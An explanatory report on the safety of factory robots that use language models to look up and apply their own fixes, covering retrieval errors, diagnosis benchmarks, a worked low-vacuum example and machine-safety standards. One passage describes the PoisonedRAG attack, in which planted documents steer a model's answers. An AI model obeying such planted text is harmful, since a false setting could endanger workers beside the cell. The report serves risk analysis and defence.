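# Safety assurance for factory robots that look up and apply their own fixes

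## Factory robots that repair their own faults

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that repeats a task such as welding, stacking or packing, often for years and usually with a fixed program. When a fault occurs, the robot typically stops and shows a code. A technician looks the code up in a manual, makes a repair and restarts the line. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can now search manuals and old repair records and propose a remedy. Engineers have also begun to connect these models to the systems that control machines, so a robot could change its own settings, program or even hardware, and carry on working.

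Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a machine will not hurt people. For factory robots, it rests mostly on an analysis that engineers make before the machine enters service, and on the assumption that the machine stays as they analysed it. Each fix that a robot applies itself puts that assumption in doubt, where a "fix" is any change the robot makes to its settings, program, tooling or surroundings to clear a fault. Many fixes will be harmless, but it is hard to identify the harmful ones beforehand while the line is running and every minute of delay costs money.

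### The parts of a robot cell

A robot arm works as part of a cell, which also includes the equipment that feeds it, controls it and keeps people away from it. For example, a cell at the end of a packing line might sit beside an aisle where people walk. Its arm lifts 12 kg cartons off a conveyor and moves them at 1.5 metres per second.

The arm holds each carton with a vacuum gripper, a frame of rubber suction cups connected to a pump. The holding force is the pressure difference across the cups multiplied by the area they seal. A 12 kg carton weighs about 118 newtons, and the cups must supply more force than that because the arm accelerates and brakes while carrying it. A pressure sensor shows whether the vacuum is strong enough to lift the carton.

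Two computers run the cell's ordinary work. The robot's controller runs the task program, the list of positions, speeds, waits and conditions that takes the arm through a pick. The line controller, usually a rugged industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), coordinates the cell with everything around it. It starts the conveyor, signals that a carton is in place and collects the fault codes.

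A separate system protects people. A laser scanner at floor level monitors an area called the protective field. When it detects a person there, it signals the safety controller, which slows or stops the arm whatever the task program is commanding. Engineers validate the safety controller's hardware and software separately from the rest of the cell because a controller failure would immediately raise the risk of injury.

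A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm or a carton that could fall. *Risk* combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, so a loose carton is a greater risk beside a busy aisle than behind a locked fence. The *risk assessment* is the documented analysis in which the manufacturer, or the integrator (the firm that assembles arm, gripper and scanner into a working cell), sets out the hazards, their severity and likelihood, and the measures taken against them. A *fault* is a condition in which a part cannot do its job, such as a split lip on a suction cup. An arm moving at full speed is a hazard even when it has no fault, and some faults, such as a dead indicator lamp, may endanger nobody.

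### What a stop costs

For most faults, the safe and simple response is to stop and wait for a person, but stopping is expensive. Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) estimates that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant $253 million a year, and that an hour's stop costs $2.3 million in a large car plant and $36,000 in fast-moving consumer goods. The chip company NVIDIA (2026) cites the annual figure at the start of a description of its software for factory agents.

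These figures are good for orders of magnitude and not much more. Siemens drew them from 181 online interviews with staff at large industrial firms between 2019 and 2023, and it sells software for predicting breakdowns. They don't quite fit together, either: 25 stops a month at an average recovery time of 81 minutes would come to about 34 hours, and Siemens reports 27. A newer survey of 3,600 senior decision-makers, ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, gives a lower range. There, 76% put an hour's unplanned downtime between $10,000 and $500,000, and another 7% put it higher. (ABB sells motors and drives, and would like factories to replace old ones.)

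An 81-minute stop costs $13,500 at ABB's lower bound and about $3.1 million at Siemens' figure for a large car plant. The carton cell's fault could cost much less than either, because one stalled packing cell won't always halt a whole plant. The conveyor may have buffer space, or there may be a second cell next door. Still, a plant manager would understandably want the arm moving again before a technician can get there.

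Siemens found that the time plants needed to restart production rose from 49 minutes in 2019 to 81 minutes by the end of its survey. It suggests this is partly because experienced maintenance workers have left and factories have already eliminated many of the easy problems. If so, the remaining faults are harder and fewer people know how to clear them, so a machine that can read the manuals could help.

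### Four degrees of autonomy

Systems that respond to faults differ in how much they do themselves, and it helps to sort them into four degrees.

- **Advising a technician.** The system reads the fault code, searches the documents and recommends a remedy. A person decides and does the work.
- **Changing a parameter.** The system alters a value that the existing program already uses, such as a speed, a waiting time or an alarm limit.
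- **Rewriting a task program.** The system changes the logic, so that the robot carries out steps, or an order of steps, that its engineers did not write.
- **Carrying out a physical repair.** The robot alters hardware, its own or a neighbouring machine's: it clears a jam, replaces a part or changes a tool.

The scale ranks how much of the work the machine does, not how dangerous that work is. Changing one number in a scanner's configuration can expose people to more harm than adding a hundred lines to a pick program. The scale also does not show whether a person must approve the change. A system may write a complete new program and wait for an engineer to accept it, or it may change a single value with nobody watching. Two products at the same degree can therefore need very different safety arguments.

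Engineers have long written automatic recovery, such as retries and fallback routines, into robot programs. They wrote these routines in advance for faults they had foreseen, so the risk assessment could take them into account. But when a language model assembles a fix from a manual and a ten-year-old repair record, no risk assessment has considered that fix.

### What is in use and what is still a prototype

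Among the systems that companies and researchers described in 2026, those that handle machine faults in real factories mostly advise people. For example, *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026) describes a software tool at the Singapore plant of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment. The tool draws on the machines' instruction manuals, data from the plant's manufacturing software and workers' expert knowledge. When a machine stalled, an engineering assistant used to look through hundreds of pages to find the error code and the recommended fix. The tool now does that search, and technicians use the answer.

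IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) lists "new agentic AI systems" among the plant's tools. "Agentic" means that the software plans and takes several steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one. The word does not show where a system falls on the scale, because an agent can take twenty steps to gather evidence and then only write a recommendation.

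NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that directs more specialised ones, works much like that. The company's worked example is a line that assembles circuit boards. An optical inspection machine raises an alert, a second agent inspects the board again, a robot carries the board to a rework station, and another agent looks for the root cause and writes a report with evidence and a recommended corrective action. The robot handles only the product, and the agents only recommend a fix for the machine that caused the defect. NVIDIA leaves it to the developers of each installation to define which decisions need an operator's review, so a factory could automate more than the example does. In November 2026 the blueprint was open only to early-access applicants.

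When NVIDIA announced the design earlier in the year, it named four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy it: Advantech, Foxconn, Pegatron and Wistron. The gains it gave for these manufacturers' own factory manager agents are projections or estimates. Foxconn, for instance, projects an 80% improvement in the time that root-cause analysis takes and a 10% drop in machine failure rates. NVIDIA reported some other results as achieved, such as 99.6% defect recall in a system that the software firm Spingence is developing for Cooler Master, but that figure is for product inspection. Advantech's agent is the most relevant to autonomy because it manages energy use in the company's own factories by itself, through heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting. That looks like parameter changing in daily service. However, a bad setting on this equipment is far more likely to make people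 uncomfortable than to injure them, so the case offers little evidence about robot arms.

Research surveys show a similar pattern. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) sorts maintenance agents into those that diagnose faults and recommend remedies, those that schedule maintenance and spare parts, those that inspect sites by robot or drone, and those that answer technicians' questions and dispatch service orders. It lists no agents that make repairs themselves. *FactoryLLM* (2026), a prototype open-source test platform, also gives advice rather than making repairs. In its case study, a language model explains faults that span a mobile robot and its fleet-management software, each of which has hundreds of pages of manuals in its own terminology.

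Changing parameters in response to a fault is still at the research stage in process plants, where fluids flow through tanks and pipes, but it is further along there than the factory-robot literature might suggest. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults for which the plant's supervisory logic has no ready response. Today an operator handles these faults by reading the alarms, procedures and trends, and steering the plant to a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown. In the tutorial's framework, language-model agents propose the recovery, and a validation step checks that each proposal is admissible before it is applied. The tutorial provides two test cases, a mixing module and a stirred-tank reactor, both rebuilt from established studies with faults that the user can configure.

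Program rewriting has now been demonstrated publicly. On 3 December, Rockwell Automation (2026) showed an agent that generates PLC code on a computer inside the plant, with no connection to an outside cloud. The agent runs in an isolated environment, where separate software limits which files, networks and credentials it can reach. This isolation protects data and systems from the agent but does not ensure that the code would move a machine safely. The agent is part of FactoryTalk Conductor, a platform that, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories*, lets users start engineering tasks with prompts in ordinary language and connects to Rockwell's programming and simulation tools. A person therefore starts the work, although having a fault on the line trigger a rewrite would not be a large technical step. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate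 Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date of commercial release. In research, *RoboDx* (2026) addresses the diagnosis and repair of faults in robot software itself.

Physical repair by robots remains a prospect, as it was a decade ago. *Robots as problem-solvers in production lines* (University of Groningen, 2016) presented a project by Lambert Schomaker, a professor of artificial intelligence, in which robots would locate and resolve problems on a production line while the human operator became a "robot trainer". In *Slashing 'Wrench Time'*, Bendigeri (2026) still writes only that AI "could" help manufacturers automate the execution of repairs.

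### How ready the robots are

A general repair robot would have to handle parts and situations that nobody programmed it for. The main candidates are robotic foundation models, large neural networks that learn from varied data and carry over to new tasks and robot bodies with little extra engineering. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), two of whom work at Siemens, tried to measure how close these models are to factory use.

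The researchers read 125 publications on industrial robotics and extracted eleven recurring demands, including adaptability, safety and compliance, real-time performance, and ease of integration. They turned these demands into 149 yes-or-no criteria. A language model, GPT-5.1, then judged the papers behind 324 robot models against every criterion, making 48,276 decisions. It considered one paper and one criterion at a time, and was told to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

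The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. Safety and compliance did worst of the eleven demands. Only eleven papers (3.4%) met even one of its criteria, and all of them are among the 50 highest scorers. The language model found text relevant to the criterion for reacting to danger in real time in 81% of the papers, but judged that only one met it. By comparison, 49 papers (15%) met the criterion for adapting in the middle of a task. This is the reverse of what self-repairing robots need, since the ability to change behaviour during a task is several times more common in this literature than any documented provision for doing so safely.

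Kube and colleagues compared a language model's marking with an expert's on three papers, which is a small sample. The language model wrongly granted a criterion in 1.9% of the cases where the expert said no, and missed 22.6% of those where the expert said yes, so they call its scores a cautious lower bound. This undercounting hardly matters at the top of the table, because the expert and the language model both found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 met 18 of the 149 criteria.

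A more serious limit is that the method grades publications. Academic authors seldom write about compliance documents, so a robot may be safer than its paper shows, particularly when an ordinary safety controller stands between the model and the people nearby. The survey also dates from March 2026 and will become outdated, though the pattern of strengths and gaps changed little across the publication years it covers. Some physical repairs need no foundation model. Robots already swap whole grippers at a tool rack under a fixed program, so a low score on this catalogue doesn't rule out simpler kinds of self-repair.

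### Six fixes for a low-vacuum fault

The carton cell on the packing line reports low vacuum. The gripper's sensor has measured a weaker pressure difference than the task program requires, the arm has stopped before lifting, and the line controller has logged the fault code. The code alone does not identify the cause, which might be a worn cup, a cracked hose, a clogged filter or a batch of dusty cartons that seal badly. Suppose that a system with access to the manuals and the repair history proposes six responses. Some address the leak, and others only make up for lost time.

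| Proposed fix | What it changes | Reason for proposing it | Degree of autonomy if the robot does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a suction cup | One worn part, for a new one of the same type | Stops the leak | Physical repair |
| Fit a heavier spare gripper | The whole tool at the end of the arm | Restores the grip with equipment already at hand | Physical repair |
| Shrink the protective field | The floor area that the scanner watches | Fewer stops when people use the aisle | Parameter change |
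| Rewrite the pick program with retries | The logic of the task program | A second or third attempt may seal | Program rewriting |
| Lower the vacuum alarm threshold | The vacuum level below which the cell reports a fault | The cell keeps running on a weaker vacuum | Parameter change |
| Raise speed by 3% | The arm's speed, from 1.5 to 1.545 m/s | Recovers lost time | Parameter change |

An advising system could instead propose any of the six changes to a technician. Whoever makes the change, the integrator's risk assessment still describes the cell as delivered, with 12 kg cartons, a speed of 1.5 m/s, and the original gripper, alarm threshold and protective field size.

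## From a fault code to a proposed fix

To get from the carton cell's low-vacuum fault to one of the six proposed fixes, a system has to detect the fault, form a query, retrieve passages from its documents, diagnose the cause, choose a procedure and turn it into parameters or robot code. It can then test the result in a simulator, if it has one. Researchers have tested most of these steps, usually one or two at a time. So far, language models seem better at writing robot code than at diagnosing the robot's faults.

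### Finding the right passage

The fault in the carton cell is easy to detect because the gripper's sensor reads below a set level and the line controller logs a code. The system builds its query from that code, the machine's name and perhaps the latest sensor readings. It then uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches documents and a language model answers from them.

The search usually compares meanings rather than exact words. In advance, software cuts the manuals into blocks of a few hundred characters, and a neural network turns each block into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Blocks with similar meanings have nearby positions. The network turns the query into an embedding too, and the software scores each block by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

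similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's embedding, d is the block's, q · d is their dot product, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the block is mostly unrelated to the query. The highest-scoring blocks go into the language model's prompt along with the question.

In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) tested a search for troubleshooting procedures on a naval system at the shipbuilder Fincantieri. The system has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures. They picked 25 sets of symptoms at random and asked about each in four ways, using either the manual's terms or looser synonyms, with or without the name of the document that held the answer. The search returned four blocks of text per question. These included the correct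 block 41% of the time when the question used the manual's terms, and 19% of the time when it used synonyms. For five of the 25 sets of symptoms, the search never found the correct block, even with the manual's terms.

One reason is that troubleshooting procedures resemble each other. In one Fincantieri manual, two entries list the same symptom, vibration readings missing from a console. The cause is a loose or damaged cable in one entry and a faulty sensor in the other, so searching by symptom alone cannot determine which entry applies.

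The language model made up for some of these misses by adapting related procedures. Rossi and colleagues read the answers of their best model, a version of Qwen small enough to run on the company's own computers, and sorted them by hand:

| How the question was put | All steps present | Some steps missing | Wrong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Synonyms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
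| Manual's terms, document not named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Synonyms, document not named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

A robot cell that builds its queries from fault codes would probably be closest to the top row, since the code and the machine's name come straight from the manufacturer. About a third of the answers in that row were still incomplete or wrong. When the researchers deleted the correct procedure from the documents, 52% to 72% of the answers were wrong. Each row is based on only 25 questions, and a larger model would probably do better.

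The study also shows how automatic scoring could lead a factory to approve a much worse system than it thought it had. Rossi and colleagues scored answers in bulk with a jury of three other language models, and the jury's scores did not fall much as the questions became vaguer. In the manual review, however, wrong answers rose from 8% to 56%.

### Diagnosing the cause

A passage about low vacuum may list several possible causes. To choose among them, the system has to interpret the machine's signals. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests this with 69,691 questions about roughly 15,000 recorded work cycles of robot arms, many with deliberately injected faults. The questions have four levels, covering what the machine is doing, what will follow from an event, what would have happened if a fault had occurred, and what someone should do about it.

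At the fourth level, a model receives the sensor readings and a description of the machine. In the troubleshooting questions, it must decide whether anything is wrong, name the root cause and describe the repair. The reference answers come from the manufacturers' error documentation or, where no error code fits, from robotics experts. Three language models score each response 0, 0.5 or 1.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 21.5% at this level, the best of six models, and the other five scored between 5.6% and 19.9%. On the 143 troubleshooting questions, GPT-5.1 got no marks for 76% and full marks for 14%. It did best on faults that cause an obvious jolt, such as a collision with a rigid object. It scored zero on a gripper that drops its load mid-movement, which is the fault that matters most for people beside the carton cell. It recognised the machine as healthy in only 14% of the normal recordings.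 That error would waste technicians' time if the system only gave advice, but it would lead a robot that applies its own fixes to keep changing settings that were already correct.

Other questions at the same level ask how to improve a machine that has one wrong setting. For example, the controller's payload mass might be set to 0 kg when the arm is carrying 1.5 kg. GPT-5.1 tended to give 8 to 12 general tuning suggestions, and the real error was either one item among them or missing. It earned full marks on one of 143 such questions, and the other five models earned full marks on none.

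The models had no manuals, so a low score can mean either that a model did not know the manufacturer's procedure or that it could not interpret the signals. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may well do better. The signals do contain a good deal of usable information, since a human expert with ordinary analysis software scored 0.96 and 0.98 on a sample from the first two levels, compared with 0.71 and 0.66 for the best model.

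The benchmark's developers also gave GPT-5.1 access to the manuals through *tool calling*. In tool calling, a language model writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, ordinary software runs the function, and the result is added to the model's prompt. The tools here included a search over nine manufacturers' documents, a forecasting program and a place to run calculations. GPT-5.1 made 471 tool calls on 525 questions, but only one was to the manual search. It scored 18% at the fourth level, compared with 25% without tools, a difference that could be due to chance. A factory can't assume that a model with access to the manual will open it, but the surrounding software can run the search before the model starts.

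### Turning a procedure into robot code

The system must then express the chosen procedure in a form the machine can execute. For a parameter change, this may be a name and a number. For a new task program, it is code in the robot manufacturer's own language, which general-purpose models are less proficient in than common programming languages.

*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's robots, and corrects them in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator. It responds to written task descriptions rather than fault codes, but a repair system would need the same components. The system searches ABB's reference manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer. The language model then uses 16 tools to upload a program to a simulated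 controller, run it and read the error log, joint positions, signals and object sizes.

The researchers tested the search on 30 queries. Adding the working examples to the manual raised precision (the share of fetched passages that were relevant) from 0.52 to 0.68 and recall (the share of relevant passages that the search fetched) from 0.41 to 0.57.

Retrieval also improved the code. Without it, the model wrote five programs that looked complete, but only one passed a check of its content. The others contained errors such as instructions that do not exist in RAPID. With retrieval, all 21 programs were structurally complete. However, a closer review of ten programs from the full system flagged four for correction and found problems including missing tools, unsafe motion patterns and excessive speed. The samples are small and cover different tasks, so they support the claim that manuals and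 examples help but do not give a dependable error rate.

The simulator then exposed errors that reading the code had not caught. In one task, a suction tool released boxes onto a pallet at a height offset of 40 mm, which worked for boxes 100 mm tall. When the program reused that offset for boxes 200 mm tall, the release point was 60 mm below the top of the box, and the box did not come free. The correct offset was 140 mm. The program was valid and every position was within reach, so the offset was the only error.

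Another task was to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. The system succeeded on the first attempt with the shorter boxes. With the taller ones, on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach, and the third placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. A later version placed all 14. In a simulator, the three failures took a few minutes of computing, but on a packing line they could drop cartons or damage the arm.

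People had prepared the simulated cell, its tools and its signal connections beforehand, and a person started each task and confirmed the result. The simulator's test of success was whether boxes ended up in the right places. Zhou and colleagues did not validate any connection to a safety controller, so a program could pass every test here and still be dangerous to someone nearby. (How to prove or test such properties is a separate problem.)

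### Recovery on physical robots

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on real two-armed robots in four tabletop tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings on a peg, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, monitored each attempt through four cameras. It first turned the task into an explicit condition for success, then checked at intervals whether the robot needed help.

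When a ring caught on the tip of the peg, for example, the vision-language model named a recovery in plain words, such as "push the stuck ring down". A separate neural network trained on recoveries moved the arms. The vision-language model then compared the scene with images from the start of the task, and the robot resumed only if the scene was ready for another attempt. If the robot had no suitable recovery, or the recovery failed, a human operator took over and demonstrated one, and the demonstration became training data.

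Each version of the system made 80 attempts, 20 per task. The original robot policy (the neural network that controls the arms) succeeded in 23.8% of them. Further training on the robots' own successes and on human demonstrations raised the success rate to 77.5%, and adding the recovery system raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the further training. There were eight more successes with the recovery system, few enough that luck may have played a part.

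Even so, a separate recovery system looks worthwhile. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), robot policies without one recovered from between 3% and 31% of their failures, though the tasks were different.

The carton cell's problem is harder in some ways than the one in *Recova*. The robots in that paper dealt with misplaced objects and had no faulty parts to diagnose, and a bad recovery would usually cause nothing worse than a fallen tile. But the design would suit a factory because the robot performs only recoveries from a list it has trained on, and hands over to a person when none of them works. This need not mean constant interruptions. On one task, human takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes in the first round to none of seven in the fourth.

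### The wrong revision of the right manual

Manufacturers revise their equipment, so a factory's document store may hold several revisions of the same manual. Embedding search is poor at telling them apart because the texts are nearly identical and a revision number adds very little to the meaning of a sentence.

Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured the effect with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documentation. Ordinary RAG answered between 34% and 58% of them correctly, depending on the language model. One question asked about a setting that doesn't exist in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, behind pages for later versions that describe the setting in detail. So a search can rank a page about a feature that a machine lacks above the page about the machine itself.

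Suppose that the carton cell's gripper has four suction cups that together seal 80 cm², and that the integrator set the alarm threshold at a pressure difference of 50 kilopascals (kPa). An earlier revision of the gripper had eight cups of the same size, sealing 160 cm², and its manual gives a threshold of 25 kPa. Each threshold is right for its own gripper because it guarantees a holding force of 400 newtons. The search returns the earlier manual, and the system proposes one of the six fixes, lowering the vacuum alarm threshold, in this case to 25 kPa. Applying the fix clears the alarm, and the leaking gripper can now run at any pressure difference down to 25 kPa.

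At that pressure, four cups hold with only 200 newtons, which is still more than the carton's weight of 118 newtons, so the arm lifts it. But when the arm brakes sideways, friction has to keep the carton in place. In a simple model, the maximum friction is the holding force minus the carton's weight, multiplied by a coefficient, here 0.5.

| | At 50 kPa | At 25 kPa |
|---|---|---|
| Holding force | 400 N | 200 N |
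| Force left after carrying the carton | 282 N | 82 N |
| Greatest friction | 141 N | 41 N |
| Hardest braking before the carton slides | 11.8 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

If the arm normally brakes at 3 m/s², the cartons stay on and the fix appears to have worked. But when someone steps into the protective field, the safety controller brakes the arm at 10 m/s², and the carton slides off with that person close by. Neither a day of normal production nor a simulation of only the normal cycle would reveal the error.

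### Other ways a retrieved fix goes wrong

A system can also have the right manual but choose a procedure meant for a different fault. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer's maintenance documents. In half of the 1,676 constructed conversations between a model and an operator, the operator mentioned something the flowchart did not cover, such as a new symptom. The models received the whole flowchart and an instruction to decline when nothing in it matched.

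When the flowchart covered the operator's report, the models named the correct next step 70% to 85% of the time. When it did not, they seldom invented a step (2.2% to 8.6% of cases) and far more often chose a real step that did not apply (15.7% to 67.4%), an error Gil de Avalle and colleagues call "forced mapping". After a failure, the models got the following step right at most 9.1% of the time, so one mistake usually led to errors in the rest of the procedure.

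The conversations were synthetic, and several of the models were old by 2026. The result still matters for safety checks because an obvious safeguard, confirming that each proposed step appears in the manual, would not catch a forced mapping. The researchers describe an "illusion of authority", since the operator sees a genuine instruction and has little reason to doubt it.

The way the software cuts up documents can cause a **lost precondition**. A manual may state "isolate the air supply" once, at the start of a chapter, several pages before the instructions for changing a suction cup. A query about the cup will match the instructions much more closely than the warning. In Rossi and colleagues' system, the blocks were 400 to 1,000 characters long and the language model received four of them, at most about a page and a half of text. Between 16% and 28% of the answers lacked some steps even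 though the documents contained the full procedure. Their count doesn't distinguish missing warnings from missing repair steps, but the software cuts up both in the same way. A trained technician would probably turn off the air out of habit, but a robot would carry out only the steps it received.

Some passages are complete and correct but contain instructions meant for a person. For an arm that has hit something soft, one reference answer in *FactoryBench* is to acknowledge the protective stop and verify the arm's posture before resuming. A technician would walk up to the cell and look at it. Software would acknowledge the stop with a single command, and could verify the posture by comparing six joint angles with their expected values. Those angles could all be correct while someone's hand is still between the carton and the conveyor. The writer did not need to mention the hand because any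 technician would see it.

Finally, someone may have supplied **a tampered document**. *TRIS* (2026) points out that RAG systems treat retrieved text as reliable by default, and describes an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG. The attacker needs access only to the document store, and plants texts with two parts. One part gets the text retrieved, in the simplest version by repeating the expected question. The other part steers the model's answer. Five such texts per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

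An attacker may find it easier to guess the queries in a factory than in a general question-answering system, because anyone with the manual knows the fault codes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted text also stays in the store, so it can affect many queries and sessions. One false vacuum threshold could reach every cell that reports the same fault. An honest mistake in an old repair record would spread the same way.

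### The argument from the manual

Someone who wants to let robots repair themselves might argue that the fix comes from the manufacturer's manual, so it is safe. There is something to this. The manufacturer knows the equipment better than anyone else and has probably tried the procedure. Manuals also make language models more accurate, as the RAPID programs showed. But this evidence only shows that a fix from the manual is likely to be better than one the model made up. For the fix to be safe, four further things have to be true:

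1. The manual is right for this machine.
2. The system has understood the manual.
3. The procedure's preconditions hold when the robot acts.
4. The manual's author foresaw a robot doing the work at production speed.

Developers of these systems reasonably reply that a factory can curate its documents by removing obsolete manuals, labeling each passage with its source and revision, and controlling who may change anything. These steps make it much more likely that the manual is right for the machine. When Stuhlmann and colleagues restricted the search to the version in question, one language model's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 85.5%. Their full system, which also records what changed between versions, reached 94.4%. Most of the gain came from a simple filter, which a factory could add cheaply.

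The filter works only if the factory's records show which gripper is on the arm. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested software documentation with a single line of versions, whereas a gripper's manual might vary by hardware revision, control software and region at once. Curation also helps protect against tampering, particularly if the system accepts documents only from sources it can verify. But even a genuine manual for the correct gripper covers only the gripper, because the manufacturer does not know that this one carries 12 kg cartons beside an aisle.

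Curating the recovery procedures partly solves the problem with preconditions. *FactoryBench* turned manufacturers' error documentation into a structured list that links each error code to a description and a recovery procedure. A factory could do the same and attach "air supply isolated" to every step that depends on it, so that splitting the text could not separate them. It could also look up procedures by exact error code instead of by embedding search. Building such a list takes skilled work. For *FactoryBench*, robotics experts had to match faults to codes and write procedures for faults that had none. The list would also record only that the air must be off, so the robot would still need a sensor or a person to confirm that it is.

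Curation gives much less support to the premise that the system has understood the manual. In *DiagFlowBench*, every model had the complete, correct procedure in its prompt, but forced mapping, where a model matches a report the procedure doesn't cover to one of its steps, was still common. When the model's only task was to spot such reports, the problem shrank but a substantial part of it remained. Gil de Avalle and colleagues recommend checking outside the language model whether the reported condition leads to the chosen step. Rossi and colleagues conclude that experts must validate the answers before anyone acts on them.

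Technicians misread manuals too, and none of these studies compared them with models on the same repairs, so a model's error rate might be no worse. But a technician holding the wrong gripper manual might notice that the drawing shows eight cups and the gripper has four, while a system that receives only the text of a passage can't make that comparison.

Curation cannot guarantee that a manual's author foresaw the relevant hazards, because it cannot add a hazard analysis that nobody made. With the right manual, the system leaves the carton cell's threshold at 50 kPa and might then propose replacing the worn suction cup. The manufacturer probably wrote the replacement procedure for a technician working beside a stopped arm with the air off. Unless the manufacturer also writes a procedure for robots, even the newest revision will lack an analysis of the hazards when a robot does the work.

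## Safety functions and the assumptions behind them

Much of the protection in the carton cell's risk assessment comes from a few functions that slow or stop the arm. Those functions depend on measurements of the arm as the integrator delivered it, such as how quickly it brakes. A fix can make those measurements wrong without changing the equipment that protects people.

### What counts as a safety function

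IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" of the equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event". (The definition also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469.) ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, instead defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury.

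One hazardous event in the carton cell is the moving arm striking a person who has walked in from the aisle. The *protective stop* is the safety function meant to prevent this by bringing the arm to a safe state, which is a stopped arm. The scanner detects the person, the safety controller commands the stop, and the arm's drives and brakes bring it to rest. The function is complete only when the arm has stopped moving, so it includes the brakes and depends on the mass they have to stop.

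Ordinary control can also stop the arm in the same way. The task program halts it above the conveyor hundreds of times a shift to wait for a carton. If that halt failed, the arm might crush a carton or hit the conveyor, but the protective stop would still be there to protect anyone in the aisle. Functions that protect product quality have even less to do with safety, since a camera that rejects cartons with crooked labels can fail without hurting anyone.

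Whether a part performs a safety function depends on what the risk assessment relies on it for. An integrator might reasonably treat the vacuum alarm as a production matter, since a weak grip usually means only a dropped carton and a few lost minutes. But the cell stands beside an aisle, and the 50 kPa threshold also keeps the carton on the gripper during a protective stop. If the integrator relied on the alarm for that, it is a safety function and must meet the reliability requirements for one. If it is in the task program anyway, the integrator either found other protection against a flying carton or overlooked the hazard. The threshold is the same number in the same program in all of these cases, so a repair system can't determine from the program which one applies.

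### How the standards fit together

Machine-safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards cover principles for all machines, and ISO 12100 is the main one. Type-B standards each cover one topic across many machines. ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety controls, and ISO 13855 covers how far from a hazard to place scanners, light curtains and similar devices. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine. ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots, and for robots built to it, it takes precedence over type-A and type-B standards where they differ, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025).

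ISO 12100 sets out the procedure for a risk assessment. Engineers describe the machine's limits and uses, including misuse they can reasonably foresee. They identify the hazards and estimate each risk, then reduce it and estimate again until the remaining risk is tolerable. They should first try to design the hazard away, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. In the carton cell, a lighter gripper with rounded edges would be safe design, the scanner is a protective device, and a painted line on the floor is a warning. Safety functions belong to the second step, with guards and protective devices, but a physical repair can undo the first step because safe design consists of physical properties like weight and shape.

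Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it, which in European terms is partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the robot once an integrator has built it into a cell, so most questions about the carton cell fall under Part 2. The United States adopts both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 (A3 is the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body), and Canada adopts the standard as CSA Z434. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* describes both countries' work to bring in the new edition.

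ISO 10218 specifies which safety functions a cell must have and draws on two families of standards for how reliable those functions must be. IEC 61508 applies to electronics and software in any industry and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849-1 is specific to machinery and grades them by performance level (PL).

### How reliable a protective stop must be

Both gradings use the average probability of a *dangerous failure* per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to do its job when needed.

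| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

A dangerous failure leads to an accident only if someone walks in while the safety function is out of order. At PL d, the usual level for a protective stop, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Nobody could confirm that rate by watching one cell. A company with a thousand such cells could have a dangerous failure roughly every six weeks and still be within the limit.

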